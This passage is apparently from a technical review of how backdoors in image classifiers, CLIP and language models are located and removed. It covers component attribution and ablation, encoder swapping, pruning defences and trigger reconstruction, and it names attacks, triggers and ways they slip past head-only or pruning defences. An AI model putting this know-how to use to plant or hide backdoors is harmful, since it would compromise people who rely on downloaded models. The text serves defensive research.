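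The backdoor in this network was fairly weak. The network's accuracy was 89% on ordinary test images and 37% when the same images carried the square. A tenth of the test images show airplanes, so "airplane" is the right answer for them anyway, and they account for at most 10 of the 37 percentage points. At least 27 points come from the other nine classes, which make up 90% of the images. The network was therefore still right on at least 30% of the images the attack was meant to change, and the attack success rate was at most 70%, compared with about 90% for the stop-sign attack by Gu and colleagues.

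Shah and colleagues used COAR-Edit on a few training images, with and without the square, to find the responsible filters. Ablating 25 filters, about 1% of the network, raised accuracy on test images with the square from 37% to 84% without any retraining. Accuracy on images without the square fell by at most 1 point, to 88% according to the graph in the conference version.

The paper doesn't report the attack success rate before or after the edit, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the backdoor is left. Attacked accuracy after the edit is 84%. If the other 16% of answers were all "airplane", the attack would still succeed on about 18% of the images from the other classes. The true figure is probably far lower, because the edited network gets 12% of images wrong even without a square, and most of those errors presumably don't involve airplanes.

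They also compared the network's outputs on each test image with and without the square. The correlation between the two rose from 0.41 before the edit to 0.92 after it, so an image that the network classifies confidently without the square is now usually classified confidently with it. This makes it unlikely that the square still shifts the margins on individual images by widely varying amounts, which the recovery in accuracy alone would not rule out. A high correlation would prove little without the accuracy figures, however, because a trigger that lowered every margin by exactly 3 would leave the correlation at 1 while causing many errors.

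The published accounts differ on how many examples this took. The main text of the longer version gives ten paired examples. In its appendix, Shah and colleagues write that they sampled ten examples, then refer to "these two examples" with and without the trigger. The conference version gives five pairs, which would make ten images in total. The number of pairs matters because, with only two, each variance in the formula comes from two numbers and may be close to zero by chance, which would give a filter a misleadingly large $t$. Shah and colleagues also count 2,306 filters in one place and 2,344 in another for what seems to be the same network design, but this hardly matters, since 25 is about 1% of either.

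The choice of images in the sample also matters. On a picture of an airplane, the attacker's class, the trigger supports the right answer, so the filters that detect it get positive scores instead of negative ones. A random sample of ten CIFAR-10 images contains one airplane on average. If the filter in the worked case scored around +0.40 on one of the ten attacked images and around −0.40 on the other nine, its $t$ would shrink from −5.9 to about −3.3. Leaving images of the attacker's class out of the target set avoids this problem.

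### Do the removed filters respond to the square?

Shah and colleagues checked the removed filters with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a filter's output. They made the maps with *input times gradient*, which multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the filter's output changes with that value. They did this for a random set of test images with the blue square and concluded that all the removed filters seemed sensitive to it.

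The conference version includes maps for eight of the 25 filters, with labels that place three in the network's first block of layers, four in the second and one in the third. This makes sense for a plain coloured square, which a network can recognise without building up a complex shape. It also fits the digit networks of Gu and colleagues, where the filters that detected the trigger were in the first layer. But when COAR-Edit corrected individual mistakes by the ResNet-50, it mostly chose filters close to the output, where a network distinguishes one kind of object from another.

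The maps are only modest evidence that these filters carry the backdoor. The researchers judged them by eye, and every image they used contained the square, so the maps can't show whether the same filters also respond to other things, such as a patch of blue sky. There are also no maps of filters that COAR-Edit left in place. The method used to make the maps tends to highlight pixels with large values, which a strongly coloured square has in at least one colour channel. The ablation result is much better evidence, because removing the filters largely stopped the attack, and the maps add a plausible reason why this worked.

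### Written text and CLIP

The second test used the CLIP version of ViT-B/16 and a collection of photographs of household objects from Materzyńska and colleagues. Shah and colleagues used four of its eight misleading words: "taxi", "twitter", "EU" and "iPad". They also made synthetic attacks by printing text on a white background and pasting it over the centre of a clean photograph. CLIP correctly classified 95% of the clean photographs, 51% of those with synthetic text and 54% of those with real text in the scene.

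They selected components using only synthetic text. The target examples were photographs with a randomly chosen synthetic word added, and the reference examples were the same photographs without it. They used a separate validation set, also with synthetic text, to decide how many components to remove, and settled on 300 of the model's 82,944 weight rows, or 0.4%. Each attention head in this model has 192 rows of its own, so 300 rows would fill about one and a half heads if they were grouped together. Nothing in the published results suggests that they are. Later researchers removed whole heads, which are much larger units.

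After the removal, accuracy on held-out photographs with synthetic text rose from 51% to 89%, while accuracy on clean photographs stayed about the same. On photographs with real text, it rose from 54% to 86%. The second result is more important because it implies that the removed rows are involved in processing text that varies in style and position. If they responded only to black print on a white rectangle in the middle of the picture, removing them would have done little for photographs with a handwritten note elsewhere in the scene.

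However, the same four words appear in both the synthetic and the real attacks, so some of the 300 rows may deal with taxis or iPads in particular rather than with writing in general. Shah and colleagues could have tested this with the collection's other four words, which they had not used to select the rows. Without that test, the result supports transfer from printed to real text but provides little evidence about words the defender did not anticipate.

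The paired photographs also differ in more than the added word, because the white label in the centre hides part of the object. A row that helps CLIP recognise the hidden part will score high on the clean photograph and near zero on the attacked one, and so get a strongly negative $t$, like the second filter in the table. COAR-Edit would then remove a row that recognises objects. Clean accuracy held up, so few of the 300 rows can have been important for recognising objects. Comparing the text label with a blank one in the same place, as Westerhoff and colleagues later did in their tests, would avoid the problem.

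Chance may also account for part of the list. If none of the 82,944 rows responded differently to text, random variation between images would still put the lowest 300 below roughly −2.8. A row with a value of −5.9 would clearly stand out from this variation, but rows near the end of the list might not. Shah and colleagues don't print the values, so readers can't tell how many of the 300 rows the defence needed to remove. Removing a few dozen harmless extra rows probably reduces accuracy only slightly in a model of this size, but it weakens the claim to have found exactly where the attack works.

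The collection also has only 180 photographs, which the researchers had to divide between selection, validation and testing. Unless they split them by object, the held-out photographs show the same objects as the ones used for selection. With 150 test photographs, an accuracy of 86% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling error could explain the difference between 89% on synthetic text and 86% on real text. But the rise of more than 30 points in both cases is far too large to be due to chance.

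The main text and the appendix conflict here too. In the main text, 15 pairs are enough to find the edit, but the appendix lists 25 target examples and their 25 clean versions. The appendix also reverses the starting accuracies, giving 51% for real text and 54% for synthetic text. The main text and the graphs both give 51% for synthetic text, so the appendix most likely swapped the two figures. This would not change the conclusion, because the improvement would be between 32 and 38 points either way.

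CLIP still recognises objects in clean photographs after losing 300 rows, but this result does not show how much of its ability to read remains. The photographs have no added words and the task is to name the object, so a model that could not read at all would do just as well.

### What a defender would need to know in advance

In both tests, Shah and colleagues knew the attack and could produce as many examples of it as they liked. That is a reasonable assumption for written text, since anyone can paste words onto photographs, and the test with real text suggests that a crude imitation of the attack is good enough. It is a very strong assumption for a backdoor, because someone who downloads a network from a stranger doesn't know whether it has a trigger, let alone what the trigger looks like, and so can't make the attacked images for the target set. COAR-Edit would have to be combined with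 a method for recovering an unknown trigger, and its results would then depend on how closely the recovered pattern matched the real one.

For a defender who has the trigger, the simplest alternative to COAR-Edit is to add the trigger to correctly labelled training images of every class and train the network a little further, so that it learns to ignore the pattern. COAR-Edit needs fewer examples and no further training, but its regressions require many runs of the network. For CLIP, 25 pairs of images would take ten million runs if each image needed as many as with the ImageNet version of the same transformer.

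The backdoor result also comes from a single network, with one trigger in one position and one target class. Retraining the same design from a different random start might spread detection of the square over more or fewer filters, and a faint pattern over the whole image might involve entirely different ones. The digit and traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues differed in this way. Some later work on repairing networks uses a broader test. *Attribution Guided Model Rectification* (2026), for example, includes ResNet-18 networks, some trained on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-10, with two logos blended half-transparently into the images as triggers.

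The tests also do not show that the defence needs COAR. A useful comparison would apply the same $t$-statistic to leave-one-out scores, which take 2,306 runs per image on the ResNet-18, less than a twentieth of what COAR used. Removing 25 random filters would be less informative, because ablating a random 1% of a network changes its outputs only a little. COAR's lead over leave-one-out may be small for an edit of only 25 filters, and a filter that strongly detects a blue square might well stand out when ablated alone. COAR should have the advantage when several filters detect the trigger redundantly, but the experiment does not show whether they did.

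Shah and colleagues describe their editing experiments as a proof of concept. They wanted to find out whether the scores are good enough to guide an edit, and they expect that simply ablating components is not the most effective way to edit a model. The two tests are encouraging on whether the scores can guide an edit. In each, a small set of examples was used to choose about 1% of the components or less, and removing them undid most of the damage on images outside the selection set. They suggest using the scores to decide which parts of a network to change and then adjusting those parts with gradients, which could remove an attack without setting whole filters to zero.

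## Which parts of CLIP a backdoor changes

COAR needs many thousands of runs per image because it estimates a component's effect only by ablating it. Searching for a backdoor in CLIP's transformer image encoder can take much less computation, because the encoder's heads and MLPs add vectors to the class token. An analyst can therefore read each part's share of the final image vector from a single run. Comparing the shares for an image with and without the trigger shows which ones the trigger changed.

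### Reading contributions from a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out this method, *direct decomposition*. For an encoder with several layers $\ell$ and several heads $h$ in each, the image vector is

$$f(x) = Pz^0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} c_{\ell,h}(x) + \sum_{\ell} m_{\ell}(x).$$

Here $z^0$ is the class token's starting value, which is the same for every image, and $P$ is a matrix that maps the class token into the space that images and captions share. The term $c_{\ell,h}(x)$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the class token, and $m_\ell(x)$ is what that layer's MLP adds, both multiplied by $P$. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Gandelsman and colleagues handle separately.

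Each term lies in the same space as the caption vectors, so its dot product with a caption's vector measures how much the corresponding head or MLP contributes to the image's similarity to that caption.

Suppose a backdoored CLIP has to label a photograph of a frog as "frog" or "airplane", and a small patch is meant to make it answer "airplane". We scale both caption vectors to length 1. For each term, we then take the dot product with the airplane caption and subtract the dot product with the frog caption. The model answers "airplane" if the sum of these differences is positive. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, which doesn't change the sign. The numbers below are invented.

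| Part of the encoder | Without the patch | With the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value and all earlier layers | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Head A, last layer | −0.9 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Head B, last layer | −0.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| MLP, last layer | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | −1.8 | +1.1 | +2.9 |

The patch moves the total by 2.9, and head B accounts for 2.5 of that. Replacing head B's term with its clean-image value would make the total −1.4, and the model would predict "frog" again.

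Gandelsman and colleagues first used the decomposition to find which parts of ordinary CLIP models matter. They took three open models trained on LAION-2B and replaced chosen terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, a procedure called *mean-ablation*. Replacing the terms of all the MLPs at once lowered zero-shot accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smallest model and from 77.95% to 76.30% in the largest. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four drastically reduced accuracy.

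They then used the terms to repair a model tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Removing the heads whose output described the background raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%. The terms can therefore guide a useful ablation, at least when separate heads encode the unwanted cue.

### Effects that pass through later layers

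Direct decomposition measures only what a part adds directly to the class token. As Gandelsman and colleagues point out, it ignores any effect the part has by changing the input to later layers. This matters for a backdoor because the part that detects the trigger may not be the part that changes the answer.

Suppose head B writes "airplane" only because a head in the sixth layer detected the patch and wrote that information to one of the patch tokens. The sixth-layer head writes the same output to the class token with or without the patch, so the decomposition gives it a change of 0. But ablating it would return head B to −0.4 and restore the right answer. Similarly, the last MLP's change of 0.2 may be a consequence of head B's output, because the MLP reads the class token after head B has written to it.

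The same caution applies to the mean-ablation results. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced an MLP's term in the sum with its mean, the later layers still received the MLP's real output. The small loss of accuracy therefore shows that MLPs add little useful information directly to the image vector, but not that the model could do without them.

COAR's scores include effects that pass through later layers, but direct decomposition takes far less compute because it needs only two runs for each pair of images. A sensible combination would use the decomposition to find the terms that change, then ablate earlier components to find out what makes them change.

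A comparison of two images also needs a control. A patch covers part of the picture, so it would alter some terms even in a model without a backdoor. If $c$ stands for a head's term in the backdoored model, $c^{0}$ for the same head's term in a clean model, and $x'$ for the image with the trigger, a better measure is

$$\big[c(x')-c(x)\big]-\big[c^{0}(x')-c^{0}(x)\big].$$

If head B's contribution rose by 2.5 in the backdoored model and by 0.1 in the clean one, the backdoor would account for 2.4.

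*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared two fine-tuned copies of CLIP ViT-L/14, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on images poisoned with the patch attack of Gu and colleagues. It labelled the output of the attention heads with TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues that describes each head's output in short phrases. In the clean copy, the heads represented largely the same concepts whether or not the trigger was present. In the backdoored copy, the trigger changed the concepts substantially, so the change comes from the poisoned training and not simply from the patch being in the image. Because TextSpan describes only heads, the comparison can't show whether the MLPs also changed.

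### Patch triggers and whole-image triggers

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoor attacks by decomposing the image vector into contributions from patches, heads and MLPs. Small patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, concentrated in the last layer, while faint changes spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs, scattered over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer were unaffected, and some kept their usual roles, such as representing colour or location.

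The way a head gathers information suggests why the shape of the trigger might matter. Gandelsman and colleagues split each head's term further, into one part per token:

$$c_{\ell,h}(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,P\,W z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer, $W$ is the head's weight matrix, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the class token gives to token $i$. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 squares, and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner fits inside one of them. A head that spread its weight evenly over the squares would give that square about 2%. For the patch to determine the model's answer, some head has to give that square far more weight or amplify the signal from it, and either would greatly change that head's term.

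A whole-image trigger leaves a trace in all 49 squares. Even a head that averages over the picture will carry the trace to the class token at full strength, so no head has to change its behaviour much. The MLPs, which process the class token after the heads have written to it, can then turn the trace into the attacker's answer. This could plausibly explain the pattern that He and colleagues found, but ablations are needed to confirm it.

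Some concentration in the last layer is to be expected. In clean CLIP models, most of the direct effect already comes from the last four attention layers, so a method based on direct effects will tend to find changes there. The last layer is also the last point at which information from the patch tokens can reach the class token. The finding is good evidence about where a patch backdoor enters the image vector, but the network may recognise the patch much earlier. The MLP result is harder to attribute to the method, because MLPs normally have little direct effect.

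Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, found a similar contrast by changing the input instead of examining components. They tested two ViT-B/32 encoders, one backdoored with BadVision and the other with BadCLIP, both with "mushroom" as the attacker's answer. BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and BadCLIP's is a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the bottom right corner. For each of 256 clean images, they tried to move the image vector as far as possible, first with a faint change to the whole image and separately with a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. The search used neither the real trigger nor the attacker's answer.

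The table shows how much each search raised the average probability of "mushroom" over a random starting pattern, and where "mushroom" ranked among the 1,000 ImageNet classes by this increase.

| Backdoor | Whole-image change | Rank of "mushroom" | Patch | Rank of "mushroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole-image trigger) | 30.61 points | 1st | 0.03 points | 218th |
| BadCLIP (patch trigger) | 0.11 points | 147th | 3.43 points | 1st |

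The patch that exposed BadCLIP was in a different place from the real trigger and had four times its area. The encoder was therefore sensitive to patches other than the exact trigger, but not to a faint change over the whole image.

This fits the idea that the two kinds of trigger work through different parts of the network, but it doesn't identify those parts. The comparison uses only one network for each kind of trigger, and BadVision and BadCLIP differ in more than the trigger's shape. For example, BadVision also trains the encoder to tell the real trigger from other adversarial noise. A more controlled test would use the same training procedure for both trigger shapes and then compare the heads and MLPs.

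### What a defence limited to heads would miss

He and colleagues propose three defences that run while the model processes an image: detecting the affected heads, repairing their outputs, and rejecting images that affect too many heads. They report that these defences are effective. Leaving the unaffected heads alone is sensible because a clean model depends heavily on its last attention layers, and switching off a whole layer could harm its performance.

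All three defences rely on heads, but a whole-image trigger mainly affects MLPs. It may still disturb enough heads for the defences to detect it. If it doesn't, a rule that rejects images by counting affected heads will accept the triggered images, and repairing the heads will leave most of the change in place. In the frog example, suppose the last MLP had moved by 2.5 and head B by 0.2. Restoring head B would lower the total from 1.1 to 0.9, and the model would still answer "airplane".

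An MLP works only with what the heads have brought to the class token, so removing the right heads should, in principle, keep the trigger from reaching it. But if every head that averages over the image carries a little of the trigger's trace, a defender would have to remove most of those heads, along with much of what CLIP uses to recognise objects.

Adding whole MLPs to the list of components helps only partly. Each layer has one MLP, which is much larger than a head, so ablating it could remove a lot of useful processing. A milder option is to replace only the MLP's direct term with its average. When Gandelsman and colleagues did this for all the MLPs in a model at once, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Their models had no planted backdoor, however, and the loss might be larger in a model whose MLPs had changed during an attack. The trigger could also still work through an MLP's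 effect on the heads of a later layer.

Using smaller components avoids having to choose between heads and MLPs in advance. Shah and colleagues scored 6,912 weight rows in each layer of ViT-B/16, and 3,840 of them belong to MLPs, so COAR-Edit could pick MLP rows if a whole-image trigger worked through them. Their backdoor experiment used a blue square and a convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether editing a few rows would be enough for such a trigger. A change spread over several layers might require editing many rows.

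### Swapping whole encoders

All of these searches are limited to the image encoder, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder. A much coarser test can show which encoder contains the backdoor. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) combined the image encoder of a backdoored CLIP with the text encoder of a clean one, and vice versa. If the attack works only with the image encoder from the backdoored model, the backdoor is in that encoder.

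Xiang and colleagues reproduced five published attacks on CLIP ViT-B/32, starting each from OpenAI's weights, and tested them mainly on CIFAR-10. Two of the attacks are named BadCLIP, so they distinguish them by first author. Wang and colleagues studied Liang-BadCLIP. The table gives the attack success rates for the four attacks on which Xiang and colleagues swapped encoders.

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
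|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 100.0% | 9.9% | 100.0% |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 9.9% | 99.9% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 9.9% | 100.0% | 9.9% | 100.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 9.9% in the first three rows is the rate expected without an attack, since about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the attacker's class. Replacing the poisoned image encoder reduces the attack's success rate to that level, but replacing the text encoder has almost no effect.

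For BadEncoder, this mostly confirms that the test works, since that attack targets the encoder that processes the triggered input. The results for Liang-BadCLIP and ContrastivePoisoning are more informative because both attacks poison the training that brings images and captions together, so the backdoor could have ended up partly in the text encoder. In these reproductions it was in the image encoder, which supports looking there for the responsible heads and MLPs.

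Xiang and colleagues could not clearly locate the ToxicTextCLIP attack, which poisons the captions used in training, because their fully poisoned model was no more likely to give the attacker's answer than the clean one. The paper that introduced the attack, *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reported that the attacker's target came first in up to 98.68% of cases. Xiang and colleagues tried other poisoning and training settings and, on the attack's own kind of test, raised the share of cases with the target among the top five from 7.5% to 21.5%. Even then, putting the trigger in a search query made the target less likely to come first. Because the reproduction was so much weaker than the original attack, these results do not rule out that poisoned captions leave a trace in some component.

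Bai-BadCLIP needs both a trigger in the image and a specially trained prompt on the text side. With both present, the attack succeeded every time. With only one, the success rate was about 10%, the same as with neither. Removing either part therefore stops the attack, which would not happen if the two were redundant detectors. But Xiang and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded fully when another system used only the image features, which is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that depends on the prompt. The image encoder may carry more of this attack than the prompt test suggests.

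None of the five attacks gave Xiang and colleagues a backdoor in the text encoder, so they built BadTextTower, which changes only that encoder and uses the string "xbtd" as its trigger. Adding the string to a query about an automobile makes it act like a query for an airplane. On pictures of airplanes, the triggered query was the best match 99.1% of the time with the poisoned text encoder and 0.1% with a clean one. The attack had almost no effect on systems that used only the image features, succeeding 0.17% of the time.

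Xiang and colleagues chose to put the backdoor in the text encoder, so its location is not a finding. The result matters because every search described so far compares what happens inside the image encoder, and so would miss BadTextTower. The attack also worked outside CIFAR-10, in image retrieval on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. There, the trigger raised the share of queries for which the attacker's target ranked first by 52.5 percentage points. CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer, so one could compare its heads and MLPs in much the same way, using queries with and without the trigger string.

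The encoder that carries a backdoor also determines which uses of the model are at risk. The three backdoors in the image encoder succeeded almost every time when a classifier used the image features, but only 0.01% of the time when Xiang and colleagues tested them in image-text retrieval. A defender who tests a downloaded model on only one task could easily miss a backdoor that works on another.

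Swapping encoders is more useful for diagnosing a backdoor than for defending against one, because it needs a clean copy of the model, and anyone who has one could simply use that. It also doesn't identify which weights are responsible, and Xiang and colleagues explicitly make no claim about this. The same idea should work on smaller parts. With two models of the same design that started from the same weights, one could replace a single layer, head or MLP in the backdoored model with its clean counterpart and measure the attack again. Unlike direct decomposition, this would include effects that pass through later layers. It would also test the pattern that He and colleagues found without zeroing components, which can push the network into an unfamiliar state.

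### Vision-language models that generate text

Few studies have looked for the components that carry a backdoor in vision-language models that generate text, such as chatbots that answer questions about pictures. There is more work on attacking these models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two attacks on models that caption images or answer questions about them, both of which can plant a backdoor without the model's original training data. Some defences use attention patterns to find where the trigger is in the image, then remove the suspicious image tokens without changing the network's components.

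The closest evidence about components comes from text-only models. Lyu studied models that classify reviews as positive or negative and found attention heads that shifted their attention to the trigger word whenever it appeared. One such head attended to "brilliant" in a clean review and to the trigger "entirely" in a poisoned one. Pruning these heads improved accuracy on reviews containing the trigger. A trigger word, like a small image patch, occupies only one or a few tokens, so it makes sense that attention heads play a large part in both kinds of backdoor.

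*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers often make certain heads in a text model abnormally similar to each other. Some heads may be unusually similar for harmless reasons, so the method also uses gradients to measure how strongly the model's error depends on each head's output. It uses both measures to identify suspicious heads.

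Lyu's work also describes another attack on text models, in which the attacker adds a term to the training objective that makes chosen heads concentrate on the trigger. An attacker can therefore influence which heads carry a backdoor. If the same is possible in CLIP, a defence that checks only the last layer might fail against an attacker who knows about it.

These findings are hard to apply to a chatbot because an attacker has more places to put a backdoor. In a model such as LLaVA, an image encoder passes its output through a small connecting network to a language model, and an attacker could change any of the three. LLaVA also uses CLIP's patch tokens from the second-to-last layer instead of the final class token. Repairing the heads in CLIP's last layer would therefore not change what the language model receives, even if it completely stopped the same backdoor in zero-shot classification.

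## Backdoors whose trigger the defender does not know

COAR-Edit and direct decomposition both compare images with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger. A defender who knows it could simply retrain the model to ignore it, so attribution would help most when the trigger is unknown, which is also when paired examples are hardest to get. Clean images are much easier to get, and most workarounds start from them.

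### Pruning with clean images only

The oldest approach looks for neurons that clean images rarely activate. Gu and colleagues had found neurons that became active only when their sticker was on a traffic sign, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this observation in *Fine-Pruning*. They ran a backdoored network on clean images and recorded the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer. They then pruned (permanently ablated) the filters, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

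Pruning changes nothing at first, because the least active filters respond to neither clean images nor the trigger. It then removes filters that only the trigger activates, which weakens the attack, and after that it reaches filters that the network needs to classify clean images. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% in a network that recognises spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% in one that recognises traffic signs.

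Pruning is a crude way to locate a backdoor. The attack success rate fell sharply only after Liu and colleagues had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's filters, most of which probably had nothing to do with the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers.

Pruning also depends on the trigger and clean images activating different filters. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that puts both behaviours in the same filters, and it evaded pruning. They therefore followed pruning with a short round of training on clean images, and called the combination fine-pruning. In some cases it reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

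Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, choosing the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ within a small limit $\epsilon$ that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under the same limit, and they assigned the attacker's label to most of the misclassified images, even though no image carried the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to trigger-detecting neurons, whose output is near zero on clean images and which slightly larger weights can be enough to switch on.

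To prune such neurons, they gave each one a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and minimised

$$\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big),$$

where $L$ is the error on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights by its own factor. The left-hand term keeps the network accurate, and the other term penalises a network that small changes can break. At the end, they pruned every neuron whose mask had fallen below a threshold. Their ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and 500 clean images are enough.

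Across six attack settings on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning with the same 500 images left an average attack success rate of 21%. Fine-pruning did worst against a pattern blended into the whole image, where the attack still succeeded 65% of the time.

Both methods date from before most work on CLIP backdoors, and fine-pruning has had mixed results since. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) tested fine-pruning against an attack that can produce any label the attacker wants. At every stage of pruning, clean accuracy fell more than the attack success rate did. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested five defences on classifiers built from CLIP. One of them reduced the success rate of seven established attacks to 1.3% or less on three datasets. The paper's text lists this defence as fine-pruning,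 but its results table labels it "FineTune", so the reduction may be due entirely to retraining. The same defence largely failed against the paper's own attack, whose trigger is an ordinary concept instead of an added pattern.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can also try to recover the trigger from the model. The usual method starts with clean images and adjusts a pattern until adding it makes the model put them all in the same class. CLIP has no fixed set of classes, so a method called DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that makes CLIP's embeddings of different images nearly the same. Adding the recovered pattern to clean images produces the paired examples that COAR-Edit needs.

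*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) combines trigger reconstruction with a different attribution score, an estimated Shapley value. It recovers a trigger and the attacker's target label, adds the trigger to clean images, and scores each neuron by its contribution to the attack success rate. It then prunes the $k$ highest-scoring neurons and trains the network on the available clean data. If there is none, the method first recovers images from the model.

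The score is the *Shapley value*, an average over all the orders in which one could remove the neurons:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[V(P_i^{\pi})-V(P_i^{\pi}\setminus\{i\})\Big].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all removal orders, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of neurons still present just before neuron $i$ is removed, and $V$ is the attack success rate with only those neurons present.

Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make an attack succeed every time. Removing only one changes nothing. In any order of removal, the attack stops when the second of the two is removed, and that neuron gets credit for the full 100-point drop in success rate. Each neuron is second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50 points. COAR gives such a pair much weaker scores when it ablates only a tenth of the components at a time.

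Much of this advantage may disappear in practice. A network's neurons can be removed in far too many orders to try them all, so *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) samples orders at random. It also abandons each order once the network's performance falls below a threshold, which takes only a small number of removals. If it stops after removing a tenth of the neurons, it will have removed both members of a redundant pair in only about 1% of the orders. The paper also gives a good reason for not simply choosing the neurons that the trigger activates most. Some normal neurons are also highly active, and they are hard to distinguish from backdoor neurons with few images.

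Reconstructing the trigger is the weak point, because a defender who reconstructs the wrong pattern will identify the wrong components. Wu and Wang note that triggers are increasingly difficult to reconstruct because they can look natural, be invisible, or change from one image to the next. DECREE doesn't detect the BadCLIP patch attack, and neither DECREE nor SSL-Cleanse, a similar detector, found the concept backdoors of Hu and colleagues.

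### Searching CLIP's text encoder

Text triggers are harder to search for because words can't be adjusted gradually. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, and the defender doesn't know $k$. AMDET, the method in *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead searches for a vector that has the same effect as the trigger when inserted at the start of a prompt.

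AMDET uses a side effect of text backdoors. The encoder turns every token of a prompt into a vector. Attention normally concentrates on the beginning-of-text token, but when a prompt contains a trigger, attention shifts to the trigger. The trigger's content then spreads to the other positions and makes their vectors similar. Their average cosine similarity is typically around 0.8, well above that of ordinary prompts.

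The search inserts one adjustable vector into each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. It changes this vector step by step to make the token vectors as similar as possible. The same steps also move the encoder's output away from its output for the plain prompt and from the output of a trusted model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, for the prompt with the vector.

This search can find a vector that acts like a backdoor even when nobody has planted one. In OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, it found a vector that made an image generator draw nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. AMDET compares this to adversarial patterns that fool a network on almost any input. To distinguish natural backdoors from planted ones, it examines how the search objective changes around the solution. The objective forms a smooth basin around planted backdoors but is irregular around natural ones.

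Mistaking the natural feature for a trigger could mislead attribution as well as detection. A defender who made paired prompts from the feature and ran COAR-Edit on them would get a ranked list of components, just as for a real backdoor. Ablating those components might damage a model that nobody had attacked.

AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.90% on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders from three families of models. This score combines recall, the share of backdoored models it caught, with precision, the share of flagged models that had a backdoor. AMDET took about five and a half minutes per model on one GPU. When attackers trained the backdoor to avoid the similarity that AMDET looks for, it still caught about 97% of the models.

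These figures are good for a search without knowing the trigger, but they come from a test in which half the models had a backdoor. For CLIP, the reported precision and recall imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean models. If only one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, about one in fifteen flagged models would actually have one. Precision on CLIP was 75.65% in the paper's additional tests, compared with about 87% in the main results.

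Without comparison to a trusted model, AMDET caught none of the backdoored models. A defender can therefore use it to check changes to a known model, but not to check a model that has no trusted related model. The tests cover only fixed text triggers that always lead to the same target, so they don't apply to the image backdoors studied in most work on CLIP.

AMDET detects backdoors but doesn't remove them. The vector it recovers could help locate them, since adding it to prompts produces the pairs that attribution needs, with and without the vector. In CLIP, the output with the recovered vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.88 with the output for the real trigger, but in SigLIP, a related model, the average was only about 0.5. The attention measurements are averages over all layers and heads, so they don't show which heads carry the backdoor.

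### Planting known backdoors to expose an unknown one

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) create the missing examples by planting their own backdoors. Their method works on language models and needs the model's weights and some clean training data. In one example, the attacker's trigger was the phrase "Current year 2024", which made a model put "Aha" in front of its answers. The defenders trained the same model to reply "What can I say" to two new triggers. They also added a term to the training objective that made the model's final-layer states for the two triggers more similar.

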